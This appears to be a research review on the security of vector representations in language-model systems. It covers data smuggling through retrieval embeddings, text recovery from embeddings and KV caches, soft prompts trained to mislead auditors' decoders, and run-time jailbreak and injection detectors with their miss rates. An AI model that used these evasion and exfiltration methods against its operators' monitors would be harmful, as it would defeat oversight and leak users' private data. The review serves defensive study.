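Kuratov and colleagues fitted 1,568 tokens of text from books into one Llama 3.1 8B vector, which is 41% of the limit. With random words, they fitted at most 792 tokens, or 21%. Fan fiction that appeared after the model's release also reached 1,568 tokens, so the result doesn't depend on the model having memorised the books.

A vector can hold more text when the text is predictable, because the model can guess much of it unaided. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the vector must supply only the missing −log₂ p bits, which is 3 bits for a token with a probability of 1/8. Measured this way, the vectors supplied nearly the same amount of information for books as for random words, averaging about 4,870 and 4,540 bits. As a rough illustration, 4,800 bits would cover 1,600 tokens at 3 bits each, but only 600 tokens at 8 bits each.

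Both amounts are about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. The vector takes up slightly more disk space than the same 1,568 tokens saved as plain text. Encoding text in a vector therefore doesn't save storage, but it fits a long passage into one slot of the model's input, in a form a person can't read.

The 1,568 figure also comes from an easier test than ordinary generation, because the model was given the correct preceding tokens at each step and had to predict only the next one. When *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) had the model continue from its own output instead, average accuracy fell from 99.96% to about 40%. In that setting, one wrong token near the start can make all the later tokens wrong.

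Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened each passage one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error, or 1,697 when the search used a 256-dimensional projection. So the large capacity is real, although many of the original vectors would not have worked in practice.

These vectors would be easy to notice in a working system. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one before the passage it encoded, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at choosing the right continuation fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. The researchers conclude that the vectors steer the model into reciting the text rather than giving it information it can use flexibly.

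### Why ordinary encoders store less

Kuratov and colleagues spent up to 5,000 optimisation steps on each passage, which took 10 to 20 minutes for larger models and longer texts. An encoder produces its vectors in one pass and can't check whether the language model will reproduce the text. Kuratov and colleagues report that encoders can usually compress text losslessly by at most about tenfold.

In *Memory Tokens* (2025), one optimised vector reproduced passages of about 200 tokens exactly, while under similar conditions an encoder called 500xCompressor scored about 0.6 on a measure of word overlap (1 is perfect). The encoder in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) is also meant to replace text, unlike a retriever's embedding model. It turns each block of tokens into one vector, which a language model takes as input.

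An attacker who can write vectors directly is not limited to what an encoder stores. A defender can't block forbidden texts just by listing the vectors that encode them, because very different vectors can encode the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same text, the cosine similarity between them was almost never above 0.8, and they were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) shows that learned vectors can also make a frozen model output many tokens at once, so reading out the text need not be slow.

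### Smuggling data through a document database

In *VectorSmuggle* (May 2026), Jascha Wanger showed how someone could hide data in a retrieval system's vectors. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The main attacker is an engineer who can add documents to a company's system and read backups of its vectors. The company's data-loss-prevention software scans documents and network traffic for sensitive material but doesn't interpret vectors. The engineer alters some vectors to encode a secret, and an accomplice with access to the stored vectors decodes it.

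Wanger describes two other attackers but does not test them. An outsider with stolen database credentials can read vectors and run searches but can't alter vectors as they enter the system. Someone who can only run searches sees which documents come back and in what order, and would learn very little from each query.

Wanger tried adding noise to vectors, shifting them all by the same offset, changing their lengths and rotating them. Another method splits a document between several embedding models. For rotation, the capacity is easy to calculate. The method treats the d numbers in a vector as ⌊d/2⌋ pairs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each pair is a point in a plane and can turn by one of 2ᵇ angles, so the vector holds at most

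C = ⌊d/2⌋ · b bits

where b is now the number of bits per angle. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 numbers. At 10 bits per angle, the ceiling is 15,360 bits, or 1,920 bytes, and Wanger's decoder recovered all of them without error even after storing the vectors at 16-bit precision.

Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* repeats the figure of 1,920 hidden bytes per vector, but a vector carrying that much data is useless for search because it no longer resembles the original. Wanger estimates that a vector can hide about 290 bytes while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. At that rate, the embeddings of 10,000 documents could hide about 2.9 megabytes.

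The accomplice also needs the original vectors, because the message lies in the difference between the original and altered vectors. The demonstration therefore applies to documents the attacker added, and doesn't show that an accomplice could decode changes to other people's records without a copy of the originals.

Most of the detection tests used OpenAI's model and 68 passages from invented company documents. Wanger repeated them with open models from the Nomic, EmbeddingGemma, Snowflake Arctic and MXBai families, then ran the Nomic model on 16,763 medical passages and 10,002 passages from the question site Quora.

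To check whether search still worked, Wanger had a language model write 204 paraphrased queries for the 68 passages. The right passage came first for 82.8% of queries, both with clean vectors and with slightly rotated ones. Noise lowered this to 80.4%, and a shared offset lowered it to 74.5%. The rotations tested were much smaller than those needed for large payloads. A 256-byte payload moves a vector about as far as the noise did, so it might do similarly little harm, but Wanger did not test this. A real database would also contain many more passages that could outrank an altered one.

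Wanger surveyed seven vector stores (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS) and found that none has a default check for altered vectors, unusual vectors or a vector's origin. The survey relied on vendors' documentation and didn't count checks that operators add themselves.

Wanger also stored altered vectors in seven configurations of FAISS, Chroma and Qdrant. Five returned them unchanged. The other two used product quantisation, a lossy form of compression, and even clean vectors came back with a similarity to their originals of 0.76 or 0.88. The compression would probably damage a hidden message, but Wanger measured only similarity and didn't try to decode one.

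### Which changes the detectors caught

Wanger tested two standard anomaly detectors, Isolation Forest and One-Class SVM. Both learn what clean vectors look like and flag vectors that differ from them. The table gives each detector's AUC on the OpenAI embeddings. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change | Similarity to original | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.501 |
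| Weak noise | 0.964 | 0.638 | 0.796 |
| Medium noise | 0.874 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Strong noise | 0.336 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shared offset | 0.527 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rotation, 64 bytes | 0.979 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Rotation, 256 bytes | 0.843 | 0.597 | 0.922 |
| Rotation, 512 bytes | 0.709 | 0.793 | 1.000 |
| Rotation, 1,920 bytes | −0.010 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

At least one detector caught nearly every change that shifted the overall distribution of the vectors, except the weakest. No detector caught small rotations with any of the five embedding models or three collections. Wanger attributes this to the fact that applying the same rotation to every vector preserves their lengths and the angles between them. But the small size of the change must matter too, because the detectors also missed the noise setting on the Nomic model, where the noise, like the small rotations, left vectors almost identical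 to their originals.

Larger payloads become detectable because real embeddings cluster in certain regions and a large rotation moves them out of those regions. When Wanger repeated the test with artificial vectors spread evenly in all directions, the detectors stayed close to chance even at 1,920 bytes.

On the medical passages, One-Class SVM detected a 64-byte payload with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.58 in the table. Wanger credits the larger training set, which had 6,705 clean vectors instead of 27. However, Nomic's vectors have a quarter as many numbers as OpenAI's, so the same payload disturbs four times the share of each vector. The 256-byte payload in the table disturbs about the same share of an OpenAI vector and gave an AUC of 0.92, so the extra training data may not have helped.

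An attacker who knew everything about a detector could make it rate altered vectors as more normal than clean ones, while keeping their similarity to the originals above 0.99. A detector that also flagged suspiciously typical vectors might catch this version of the attack. Wanger did not test whether these altered vectors could also carry a message. *VectorSmuggle* recommends using anomaly detection only as a first filter and relying mainly on VectorPin, a scheme for signing vectors.

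### Why not steal the documents directly?

Wanger argues that someone who can already read the vectors may still have a reason to hide data in them, because a bulk export is a large, unusual transfer that monitoring may flag, while altered vectors can leave with routine traffic. Hidden markers could also help an accomplice find a few valuable documents among thousands, and the database would still look normal to investigators.

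This answers only part of the objection. The vectors still have to reach the accomplice, so the method is most useful when the accomplice already has a legitimate reason to receive them, for example as a backup contractor. The engineer also has to know a secret to encode it, but *VectorSmuggle*'s table of attackers' abilities lists this engineer as unable to read the source documents. The scenario makes more sense if the engineer can read them but can't get them past the company's software. Researchers can also recover text from ordinary embeddings, so a thief who obtains the vectors may not need a hidden message.

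An attacker has more reason to hide data in embeddings when their software has no other way to send it. In *Your Model Is Leaking*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider an organisation that runs a language model without an outside connection but exports records of its internal vectors for auditing. A compromised plug-in can see a confidential label and alter the vectors, but it can't write files or use the network. It adds one of 16 prearranged patterns to the vectors, the normal recording software saves the result, and someone outside with a matching decoder reads the label.

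With 16 patterns, each request carries only 4 bits, far less than the payloads in *VectorSmuggle*, but that can be enough to reveal sensitive information. In one example, the label shows that a medical consultation belongs to a restricted clinical trial. On nine models, the decoder identified the right pattern 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The models' outputs barely changed, and none of five detectors had an AUC above 0.56. The attack fails if untrusted software can't write to the internal vectors, or if the records never leave the organisation.

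### Messages for people and instructions for models

*VectorSmuggle* and Li et al. demonstrated smuggling data past people to an outsider who can decode it. Checking the language model's answers for signs of manipulation would miss the theft because the message isn't meant for the model.

Text can carry hidden data as well. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, fine-tuned models to encode a secret from the prompt in their choice of words while writing fluent answers. In this case, the internal vectors help the defender, because simple classifiers could read the secret from the fine-tuned models' later layers with up to 33% higher accuracy than from those of the original models.

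Instructions meant for the receiving model have to change what it does. Researchers have shown that soft prompts can override refusals and that caches can pass on instructions from a malicious document. But a soft prompt doesn't also have to work as a document's embedding, and the instructions behind those caches were originally readable text. None of these studies hid working instructions in a document vector that still ranked normally in search.

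The spare capacity measured in *VectorSmuggle* doesn't prove that this is possible, because a language model doesn't have the accomplice's decoder and can respond only to what its own layers detect. The jailbreaks by Li, Fung and colleagues give some reason to expect it, since they changed a model's behaviour by altering vectors too slightly to change the word nearest to each one. If someone combined the two, systems like *xRAG* and agents that receive tool results as vectors would be exposed.

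## Recovering text from vectors

Embedding inversion reconstructs an input from its vector, whereas many detectors only give the vector a score. Someone who steals a database of embeddings can use inversion to try to recover the original documents. An operator who finds an unexplained vector in the same database can use it to investigate what the vector encodes before a model uses it. A partly correct reconstruction can still be useful to the thief, but the operator needs to know whether the reconstruction is right, even if someone designed the vector to mislead.

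### Guess, embed, compare and correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated inversion as a search for the text whose embedding is closest to a known vector e:

maximise cos(E(x), e) over texts x

where E is the embedding model. Nobody can try every text, so their method, Vec2Text, trains one network to guess a text from e and another to correct the guess. The corrector receives the guess, its embedding, the target e and the difference between the two vectors. It writes a new guess, the embedding model embeds that, and the process repeats. The attacker has to be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights. At 2023 prices, embedding five million passages to train the networks cost about $35.

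In one example, the hidden sentence described the German glass artist Nabo Gass, born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthplace and birth year (1974), and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess reached 0.99, though the day and town were still wrong. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

Vec2Text's accuracy depends mostly on the comparison step. After 50 rounds, a version that embedded each guess recovered 52.0% of 32-token passages exactly, while a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them recovered 4.2%. Keeping several candidate texts in each round improved the results further. The table gives the best results from 2023. BLEU measures overlap in short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100.

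| Embedding model and texts | Average length | First guess exact | Vec2Text exact | Vec2Text BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 0% | 92.0% | 97.3 |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 0% | 60.9% | 83.4 |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% | 55.0 |

An embedding can leak private information even when the full text can't be recovered exactly. On 32-token extracts from clinical notes, with invented names in place of the patients' real ones, Vec2Text reproduced only 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names. It also made plausible mistakes, such as changing the surname Arntson to Arpson, which would lead an auditor who relied on the reconstruction to look for the wrong patient.

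In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text on two newer commercial embedding models and on GTR. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of several categories and ignored capitalisation when counting exact matches.

| Texts | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
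| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate per round. In the 2023 experiments, keeping several candidates had raised exact recovery on GTR from 40.6% to 92.0%. GTR was also the hardest model to invert in Elaasar and Lopes's test, although it was the oldest. Some of the health result may also come from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess without much help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes ran no comparison with shuffled or missing embeddings, so the size of that effect is unknown.

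### Inversion with fewer queries, and without the embedding model

Unlike Vec2Text, which has to query the embedding model in every round, the decoder in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes no queries during the attack, so the company that runs the embedding model would see no unusual traffic. The decoder has about 78 million trainable parameters and reached accuracies between 75.2% and 81.3% on three recent embedding models. Training it still required two million example texts.

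*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes the training stage instead. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker scores them with a local embedding model and a linear map into the victim's embedding space. Each query to the victim's model improves the map. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published methods for reconstructing text and concludes that they all need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

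An attacker with neither can first translate the vectors into the space of a model they do have. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called vec2vec, which needs no text embedded by both models. The method relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns. Suppose one model places three groups of texts at 0, 40 and 130 degrees in a two-dimensional space, and another places them at 90, 130 and 220 degrees. The gaps match, so an attacker can line up the groups by rotating the first space 90 degrees, without knowing what the texts say.

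Real embedding spaces have hundreds of dimensions and match only approximately, so vec2vec trains a translator F in one direction and a translator G in the other. A further network tries to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and training rewards F and G for fooling it. Another part of the objective makes a round trip return to its starting point by reducing

‖G(F(u)) − u‖²

for each vector u, and a third preserves the similarities between pairs of vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip or the similarity term, the share of correct matches for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

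With both terms, the translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 alternatives between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. On medical records, the range was 46% to 100% when both models were built on the same kind of network and 1% to 60% otherwise. Jha and colleagues also passed translated vectors from 50 corporate emails to an existing inversion method. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed some information about 80% of the emails. Revealing some information is a much lower standard than recovering the text. For example, one output that met it described an expense report awaiting approval as an "upcoming expense statement".

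The medical result also depended on data that a thief with only the stolen patient records would lack. The translators had been trained on a million embeddings of Wikipedia-based text made by the supposedly unknown model. For one pair of models, the share of correct matches was 81% with 50,000 such embeddings but 1% with 10,000. A small database is therefore much less useful to the thief.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) reduces the computation needed for translation. It groups the vectors in each space into clusters, matches clusters across the spaces by their relationships to the other clusters in their own space, and fits a linear map. It needs about 60,000 samples and an ordinary processor, and Dar reports that it matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy. Keeping an embedding model's name secret is therefore a weak defence for a large database.

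### Noise, truncation and quantisation

Morris and colleagues tested whether random noise could prevent inversion without spoiling search. They added a random value, scaled by λ, to every number in GTR's embeddings. They measured search quality with NDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant documents always come first.

| Noise level λ | Search quality | BLEU of recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
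| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

With noise at λ = 0.01, recovery nearly collapsed, while search quality fell by about 2%. If the vectors have length 1, this noise lowers the cosine similarity with the original to about 0.96. The noisy vector is usually still close enough to find the right document, but the noise obscures the small differences that Vec2Text uses to correct a date or a comma.

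The attacker in this test had trained on clean vectors, and training on noisy ones might recover some of the lost performance. Noise that keeps search working also can't hide a document's general subject from a thief who can embed their own queries. If a vector still matches a query about a disease, the thief can use that query to learn that the document concerns the disease.

Quantisation stores each vector in fewer bits, which also changes its values. In Wanger's *VectorSmuggle* experiments, product quantisation changed clean vectors more than noise at λ = 0.01 would. This should make text harder to recover, but an attacker can train on quantised vectors too. Wanger did not measure how quantisation affected search.

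Truncation, which keeps only some of a vector's numbers, removes information, but 256 numbers at 16 bits each could in principle still hold about 240 tokens. Elaasar and Lopes suggest testing truncation as a defence, but warn against inferring its effect by comparing models with different vector lengths. Mistral's vectors are longer than GTR's, yet reconstructions of paraphrased requests had a BLEU score of 13.8 for Mistral and 24.4 for GTR.

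### Prompts recovered from a cache

Text is much easier to recover from a KV cache than from a retrieval embedding, because the cache has separate entries for every token in every layer, while the embedding summarises a whole passage in one vector. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Anyone with a public copy of the model can compute these keys and values for the whole vocabulary and match each first-layer entry in an intercepted cache to the nearest one.

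Baser and colleagues tried this attack on caches that a mapper had translated for another model. They used 500 invented private records, such as medical forms and bank disputes, each with ten fields. The attacker knew only the receiving model, not the sender or the mapper. With NVIDIA's linear mapper for the Qwen pair, fitted on web pages, the attack recovered 94.6% of tokens and every field of every record. The Llama mappers were less accurate in the first layer, so the attack recovered only 79.4% to 94.1% of tokens. It still recovered names and diagnoses, but not most strings of digits.

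Withholding the first layer would not protect the text, because classifiers trained on public text recovered 51% to 86% of tokens from deeper layers of the translated Qwen caches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) found that most errors in recovering text from a model's last layer involved common words such as articles and prepositions. Its method almost perfectly recovered the words that carry the content, which are usually the ones an attacker wants.

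Baser and colleagues argue that any useful mapper will leak the prompt in this way, because it must reproduce the receiving model's first-layer entries. Encrypting the cache in transit would stop an outside observer, but a receiving agent with permission to use the cache could still learn more from it than it is allowed to.

### Training a sender to hide private inputs

Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, tried to remove private information before a cache leaves its sender. LCGuard trains a small network g to alter the cache while a decoder tries to reconstruct the sender's private input from the result. The decoder minimises its reconstruction error L_rec, and g is trained to

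minimise L_task − β L_rec

where L_task measures errors on the agents' shared task and β sets the weight on privacy. Training alternates between the two, so g has to keep adapting to an improved decoder. After training, the sender keeps g and discards the decoder.

The table shows results for four Qwen3 4B agents working in sequence on PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark. A language model judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the private input.

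| Protection | Task score | Helpfulness | Private inputs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.780 | 87.1% |
| Agents trained to write discreet answers (PrivAct) | 70.0% | 0.612 | 84.5% |
| Random noise in the cache (ADAPT) | 42.0% | 0.285 | 33.2% |
| LCGuard, each agent trained separately | 67.1% | 0.650 | 25.9% |
| LCGuard, all agents trained together | 71.0% | 0.710 | 21.6% |

With PrivAct, the agents' visible answers revealed less, but their caches revealed almost as much as before. LCGuard also kept most of the speed advantage of sharing caches. On another benchmark, sharing caches with LCGuard took 28% as long as exchanging text, compared with 24% for unprotected caches.

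Even small attack models could still recover more than a fifth of the private inputs. In a separate test with less weight on privacy, recovery rose from 28.5% with a very small decoder to 36.5% with a four-layer transformer. An attacker could train a much larger decoder.

LCGuard's transformation also applies only to the cache's final layer. If a system sends the earlier layers unchanged, an observer can ignore the protected layer and use the first-layer lookup. Asif and colleagues did not test that attack. A safer version would have to transform every layer the sender transmits.

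LCGuard poses a problem for auditors too, because a cache altered to resist an attacker's decoder may also resist one used by the receiver. An operator who wants both privacy and inspection would have to examine the cache before the sender transforms it.

### Three ways to put a vector into words

The simplest method is to list the rows of the token table closest to the vector. It needs no training and works well on ordinary text input, where each vector is a row of the table. It mostly fails on images. For example, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues got meaningless strings from LLaVA's patch vectors.

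An auditor can instead let the language model process the vector and read the output. That worked better on the same images, where the model named parts of the cat. An auditor can also place an unknown vector in an ordinary prompt and ask the model what the vector represents. *inversedMixup* (2026) describes earlier work by Tennenholtz and colleagues that used language models this way. A vector from a different model first needs an adaptor, such as the one *inversedMixup* trains to convert embeddings for its language model. A poor adaptor could make the language model describe something the original vector didn't contain.

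Asking the model to describe the vectors is riskier with a soft prompt, because the soft prompt can also change the answer. A soft prompt that makes a model state a chosen falsehood could presumably also make it describe the soft prompt falsely.

A separately trained decoder avoids this problem if the vector being examined can't control it as easily. Vec2Text is one such decoder, and *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding* (2024) used it to show what information a search system had encoded from a conversation. *Rep2Text* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct a passage from a language model's internal vector for the last token. For passages of 16 tokens, its word-overlap score was 0.46 out of 1. The score fell to 0.30 at 128 tokens and stayed there at 256, although the decoder still identified the general topic fairly well. An auditor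 could use it to tell that a vector concerns banking, but not to check an account number.

Trained decoders have a weakness of their own: they tend to produce fluent text from any input. *Rep2Text* trained its decoder on vectors from real passages. Many soft prompts and image vectors correspond to no passage, and training only on text doesn't teach a decoder to report that.

### When a reading can be trusted

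An auditor can check text recovered from a retrieval embedding by embedding it again and comparing the result with the original vector. Morris and colleagues treat a similarity of exactly 1 as confirmation, since they found no evidence of different texts sharing an embedding. A similarity of 0.99 isn't enough, as the wrong birthplace in the Nabo Gass example shows. If the similarity is below 1, the decoder may have made a mistake, or someone may have altered the vector to hide data in it. Słowikowski and Majewski provide a similar check for internal vectors, using the total error left after their method chooses its tokens.

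Neither check works for a soft prompt that has no equivalent text, and the words nearest to its vectors can be misleading. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) trained soft prompts to perform one task while keeping their vectors closest to the words of a different text, such as the definition of another task. The constraint lowered performance by at most about 2% compared with the best unconstrained soft prompt.

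This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest word. Training can adjust a vector until the model behaves as desired without changing its nearest word. The nearest words also failed to reveal the altered vectors in the jailbreaks by Li, Fung and colleagues.

Later methods have made readings more informative, especially for images, and have added ways to check recovered text. But an attacker who can run the auditor's decoder can still include its output in the training objective and search for a harmful vector that decodes to a harmless description. Training against the defence worked for BadVision and for the attack on HandoffGuard, and there is no obvious reason a decoder that outputs words would be immune.

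To validate a decoder's reading of a vector, an auditor would have to show that it predicts what the vector does. If the decoder describes a soft prompt as "summarise in French", the auditor can give those words to a clean copy of the model and compare its answers on new inputs with those the soft prompt produces. Close agreement would support the reading for inputs of that kind, but the test could still miss a backdoor that needs a trigger. If the decoder describes an image patch's vector as "tail", the auditor could remove or replace the vector and check whether the model stops mentioning the tail.

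Auditors need to test the decoder on vectors whose effects they already know, including soft prompts like those of Khashabi and colleagues that were trained so that the decoder would misread them. They also need to run it on random and shuffled vectors as controls, to measure how often it invents a plausible description. Until the decoder passes these tests, auditors have good reason to investigate a vector with a suspicious description but little reason to approve one because its description looks innocent.

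## Detectors that inspect vectors at run time

Run-time detectors compute a score from the vectors and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. The filter that rejected caches with unusually large keys worked this way, as did the anomaly detectors that missed small rotations in stored embeddings. These detectors don't interpret the vectors, because an auditor may spend hours interpreting a single suspicious one and a system in use has to accept or reject each input within a fraction of a second. Unlike a scan before installation, which examines a component once, a run-time detector examines every input, including any that contains a backdoor's trigger.

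### Where a detector can sit

A detector at the encoder's output checks the picture's vectors before the connector processes them. It can compare those vectors with an embedding of the user's question, and developers can use the same detector with different language models. It can't detect later problems, such as tampering in the connector. It would probably also miss a backdoored encoder like BadVision's, whose vectors for a triggered photograph look normal. The operator could run the detector on a separate, clean encoder, but it would then check different vectors from those the language model receives.

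A detector at the connector's output receives the same vectors that the language model receives from the picture, so it could in principle notice a tampered connector. It would need examples of normal vectors from that connector, and it would have no information about how the language model will combine the picture with the question. Each of the three multimodal detectors described below uses one of the other two positions.

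A language model computes a vector for each input position at every layer. The vector at the last position can draw on everything before it, including text, image vectors, soft prompts and a received cache. A detector applied to that vector can respond to combinations of inputs, such as the vague question and altered picture that Shayegani and colleagues used together. But the operator needs access to the model's internal vectors and must fit a separate detector for each model.

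### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest method measures how far a vector z lies from normal data. The score can be the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among vectors from harmless inputs. This needs no examples of attacks, but it can't distinguish an attack from a harmless input that is merely unusual, such as a scan of a medieval manuscript. RCS-KCD, a detector that Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, used for comparison, therefore also measures the distance to known attacks:

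s(z) = d₄₀(z, harmless) − d₄₀(z, malicious)

Here d₄₀ is the distance to the 40th-nearest example of each kind. If the two distances are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5.

A probe learns from labelled attacks and harmless inputs. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · z + b)

where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The detector raises an alarm if p exceeds a threshold τ.

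Azov and colleagues' detector, SALLIE, replaces the learned weights with a vote among neighbours. In each chosen layer, it finds the k labelled examples most similar to the input and calculates the fraction that are malicious. The score is the average of these fractions. With k = 5 and three layers in which 5, 4 and 3 neighbours are malicious, the score is 0.8, which would exceed a threshold of 0.65.

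The last method builds a model of normal behaviour and needs no examples of attacks. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a small classifier for each layer of a vision-language model to estimate the probability that a request is unsafe. Each input thus produces a list of probabilities S, one per layer. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, on lists from safe requests only. The score is the rebuilding error

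δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

where Ŝ is the rebuilt list. Attacks should give larger errors because the autoencoder never practised on the patterns they produce. The layer classifiers did learn from 100 plainly harmful requests, but none of those used a jailbreak technique.

SelfGuard, which Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SelfGuard*, uses no real harmful examples in training. It passes the picture and the question through CLIP and computes

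E = αS₁ + βS₂ + γS₃

where α, β and γ are weights from training. S₁ rises when the picture and the question don't match, S₂ when the format of the request looks manipulated, and S₃ when the input has an unusual pattern of resemblance to a stored list of harmful concepts. Jing and colleagues trained it on harmless pairs and on altered copies of them, for example with the questions swapped or a harmful concept inserted.

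### What the detectors caught

Azov and colleagues fitted SALLIE to three small vision-language models, using about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. The test set had 1,559 jailbreaks and prompt injections, some in text and some in images, and 1,060 harmless inputs. They set each threshold to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on a separate validation set.

| Model | Text attacks missed | Text false alarms | Image attacks missed | Image false alarms |
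|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.2% | 6.0% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 34.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 60.1% | 0.2% | 71.8% | 0% |

Two of the six false-alarm rates were at least 60 times the limit that the same thresholds had met in validation. The averages also obscure the result on Gemma 3, where SALLIE missed all 140 injections from ASTRA, a collection whose text Azov and colleagues had turned into images. On that model, it missed only about 1% of the injections from another collection, VPI-Bench. On Phi-3.5, it caught every injection from both.

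To compare detectors, Azov and colleagues mainly use F1. If a detector catches C attacks, misses M and raises A false alarms,

F1 = 2C / (2C + A + M)

so a perfect detector scores 1. SALLIE on Phi-3.5 scored 0.87 overall. GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial language model that judged the same inputs directly, scored 0.93, although it missed a third of the image jailbreaks. RCS-KCD scored 0.91 on Phi-3.5 but wrongly flagged 32% of harmless text. It was also unstable. Three training runs on Gemma 3 gave F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32 for text.

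Liang and colleagues tested their detector on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM with five kinds of jailbreak that it had not been trained on, two of which altered an image's pixels by gradient-based search. The average AUC was 0.9999 on every model when the harmless inputs were 400 questions from SEED-Bench, and between 0.968 and 0.982 when they were 400 questions from MM-Vet2.

A working detector also needs a fixed threshold. Liang and colleagues set theirs so that 90% of the harmless questions in a third collection scored below it. Their F1 scores imply false alarms on about 1% to 3% of the SEED-Bench questions. They don't give a false-alarm rate for MM-Vet2, but the average MM-Vet2 score was above the threshold on all three models. On LLaVA, the threshold was 0.075, the average score 0.107 and the highest score 0.747. For the average to be that high, at least 4.8% of the questions must have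 exceeded the threshold, and the true share was probably much larger.

SelfGuard's AUC was 0.975 across three jailbreak collections. Jing and colleagues then made the harmless inputs less typical by adding instruction templates, longer wording and multi-step questions. With these inputs, SelfGuard caught 99.1% of attacks but flagged 20.2% of the harmless inputs. The other detectors they tried flagged at least 26.6%. In a separate test, SelfGuard flagged 18.3% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

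All three studies tried to detect jailbreaks or injected instructions, and none tested soft prompts or transferred caches. SelfGuard's AUC stayed above 0.96 on images whose pixels attackers had optimised to draw out harmful answers. But an attacker who makes a model mistake two cats for two dogs isn't requesting anything harmful, so a detector of harmful requests would have little to detect.

### How much depends on the threshold

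Azov and colleagues also tried SALLIE on Gemma 4 E2B, a model they had not used when choosing its settings. They gave it reference vectors from the new model but kept the number of neighbours, the range of layers and, at first, the threshold of 0.90. F1 on images was 0.68. Lowering only the threshold, to 0.61, raised it to 0.98. SALLIE then caught 623 of 646 attacks, with three false alarms on 460 harmless images.

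At the higher threshold, SALLIE could have raised at most three false alarms, so an F1 of 0.68 means that it caught only about half of the attacks. Its scores separated attacks from harmless images well, but the threshold was too high.

An operator could find the new threshold using only harmless examples, because the rule amounts to choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 0.1% of them. The validation set had only 1,000 harmless images, so the limit allowed one false alarm, and one or two unusual images could determine the threshold. This may help explain why the false-alarm rates in the table were so far from 0.1%.

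Recalibration did not always work. It raised F1 for text on Gemma 4 only from 0.62 to 0.79 and left F1 for images on Gemma 3 at 0.71. For text on SmolVLM2, no threshold met the limit. SelfGuard is also sensitive to its threshold. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.50 reduced the share of attacks caught from 91.7% to 68.8%.

A well-chosen threshold can also go out of date. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to an updated version of the underlying language model without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, because it depends only on how the scores rank, and an update can raise all the scores without changing their ranking much.

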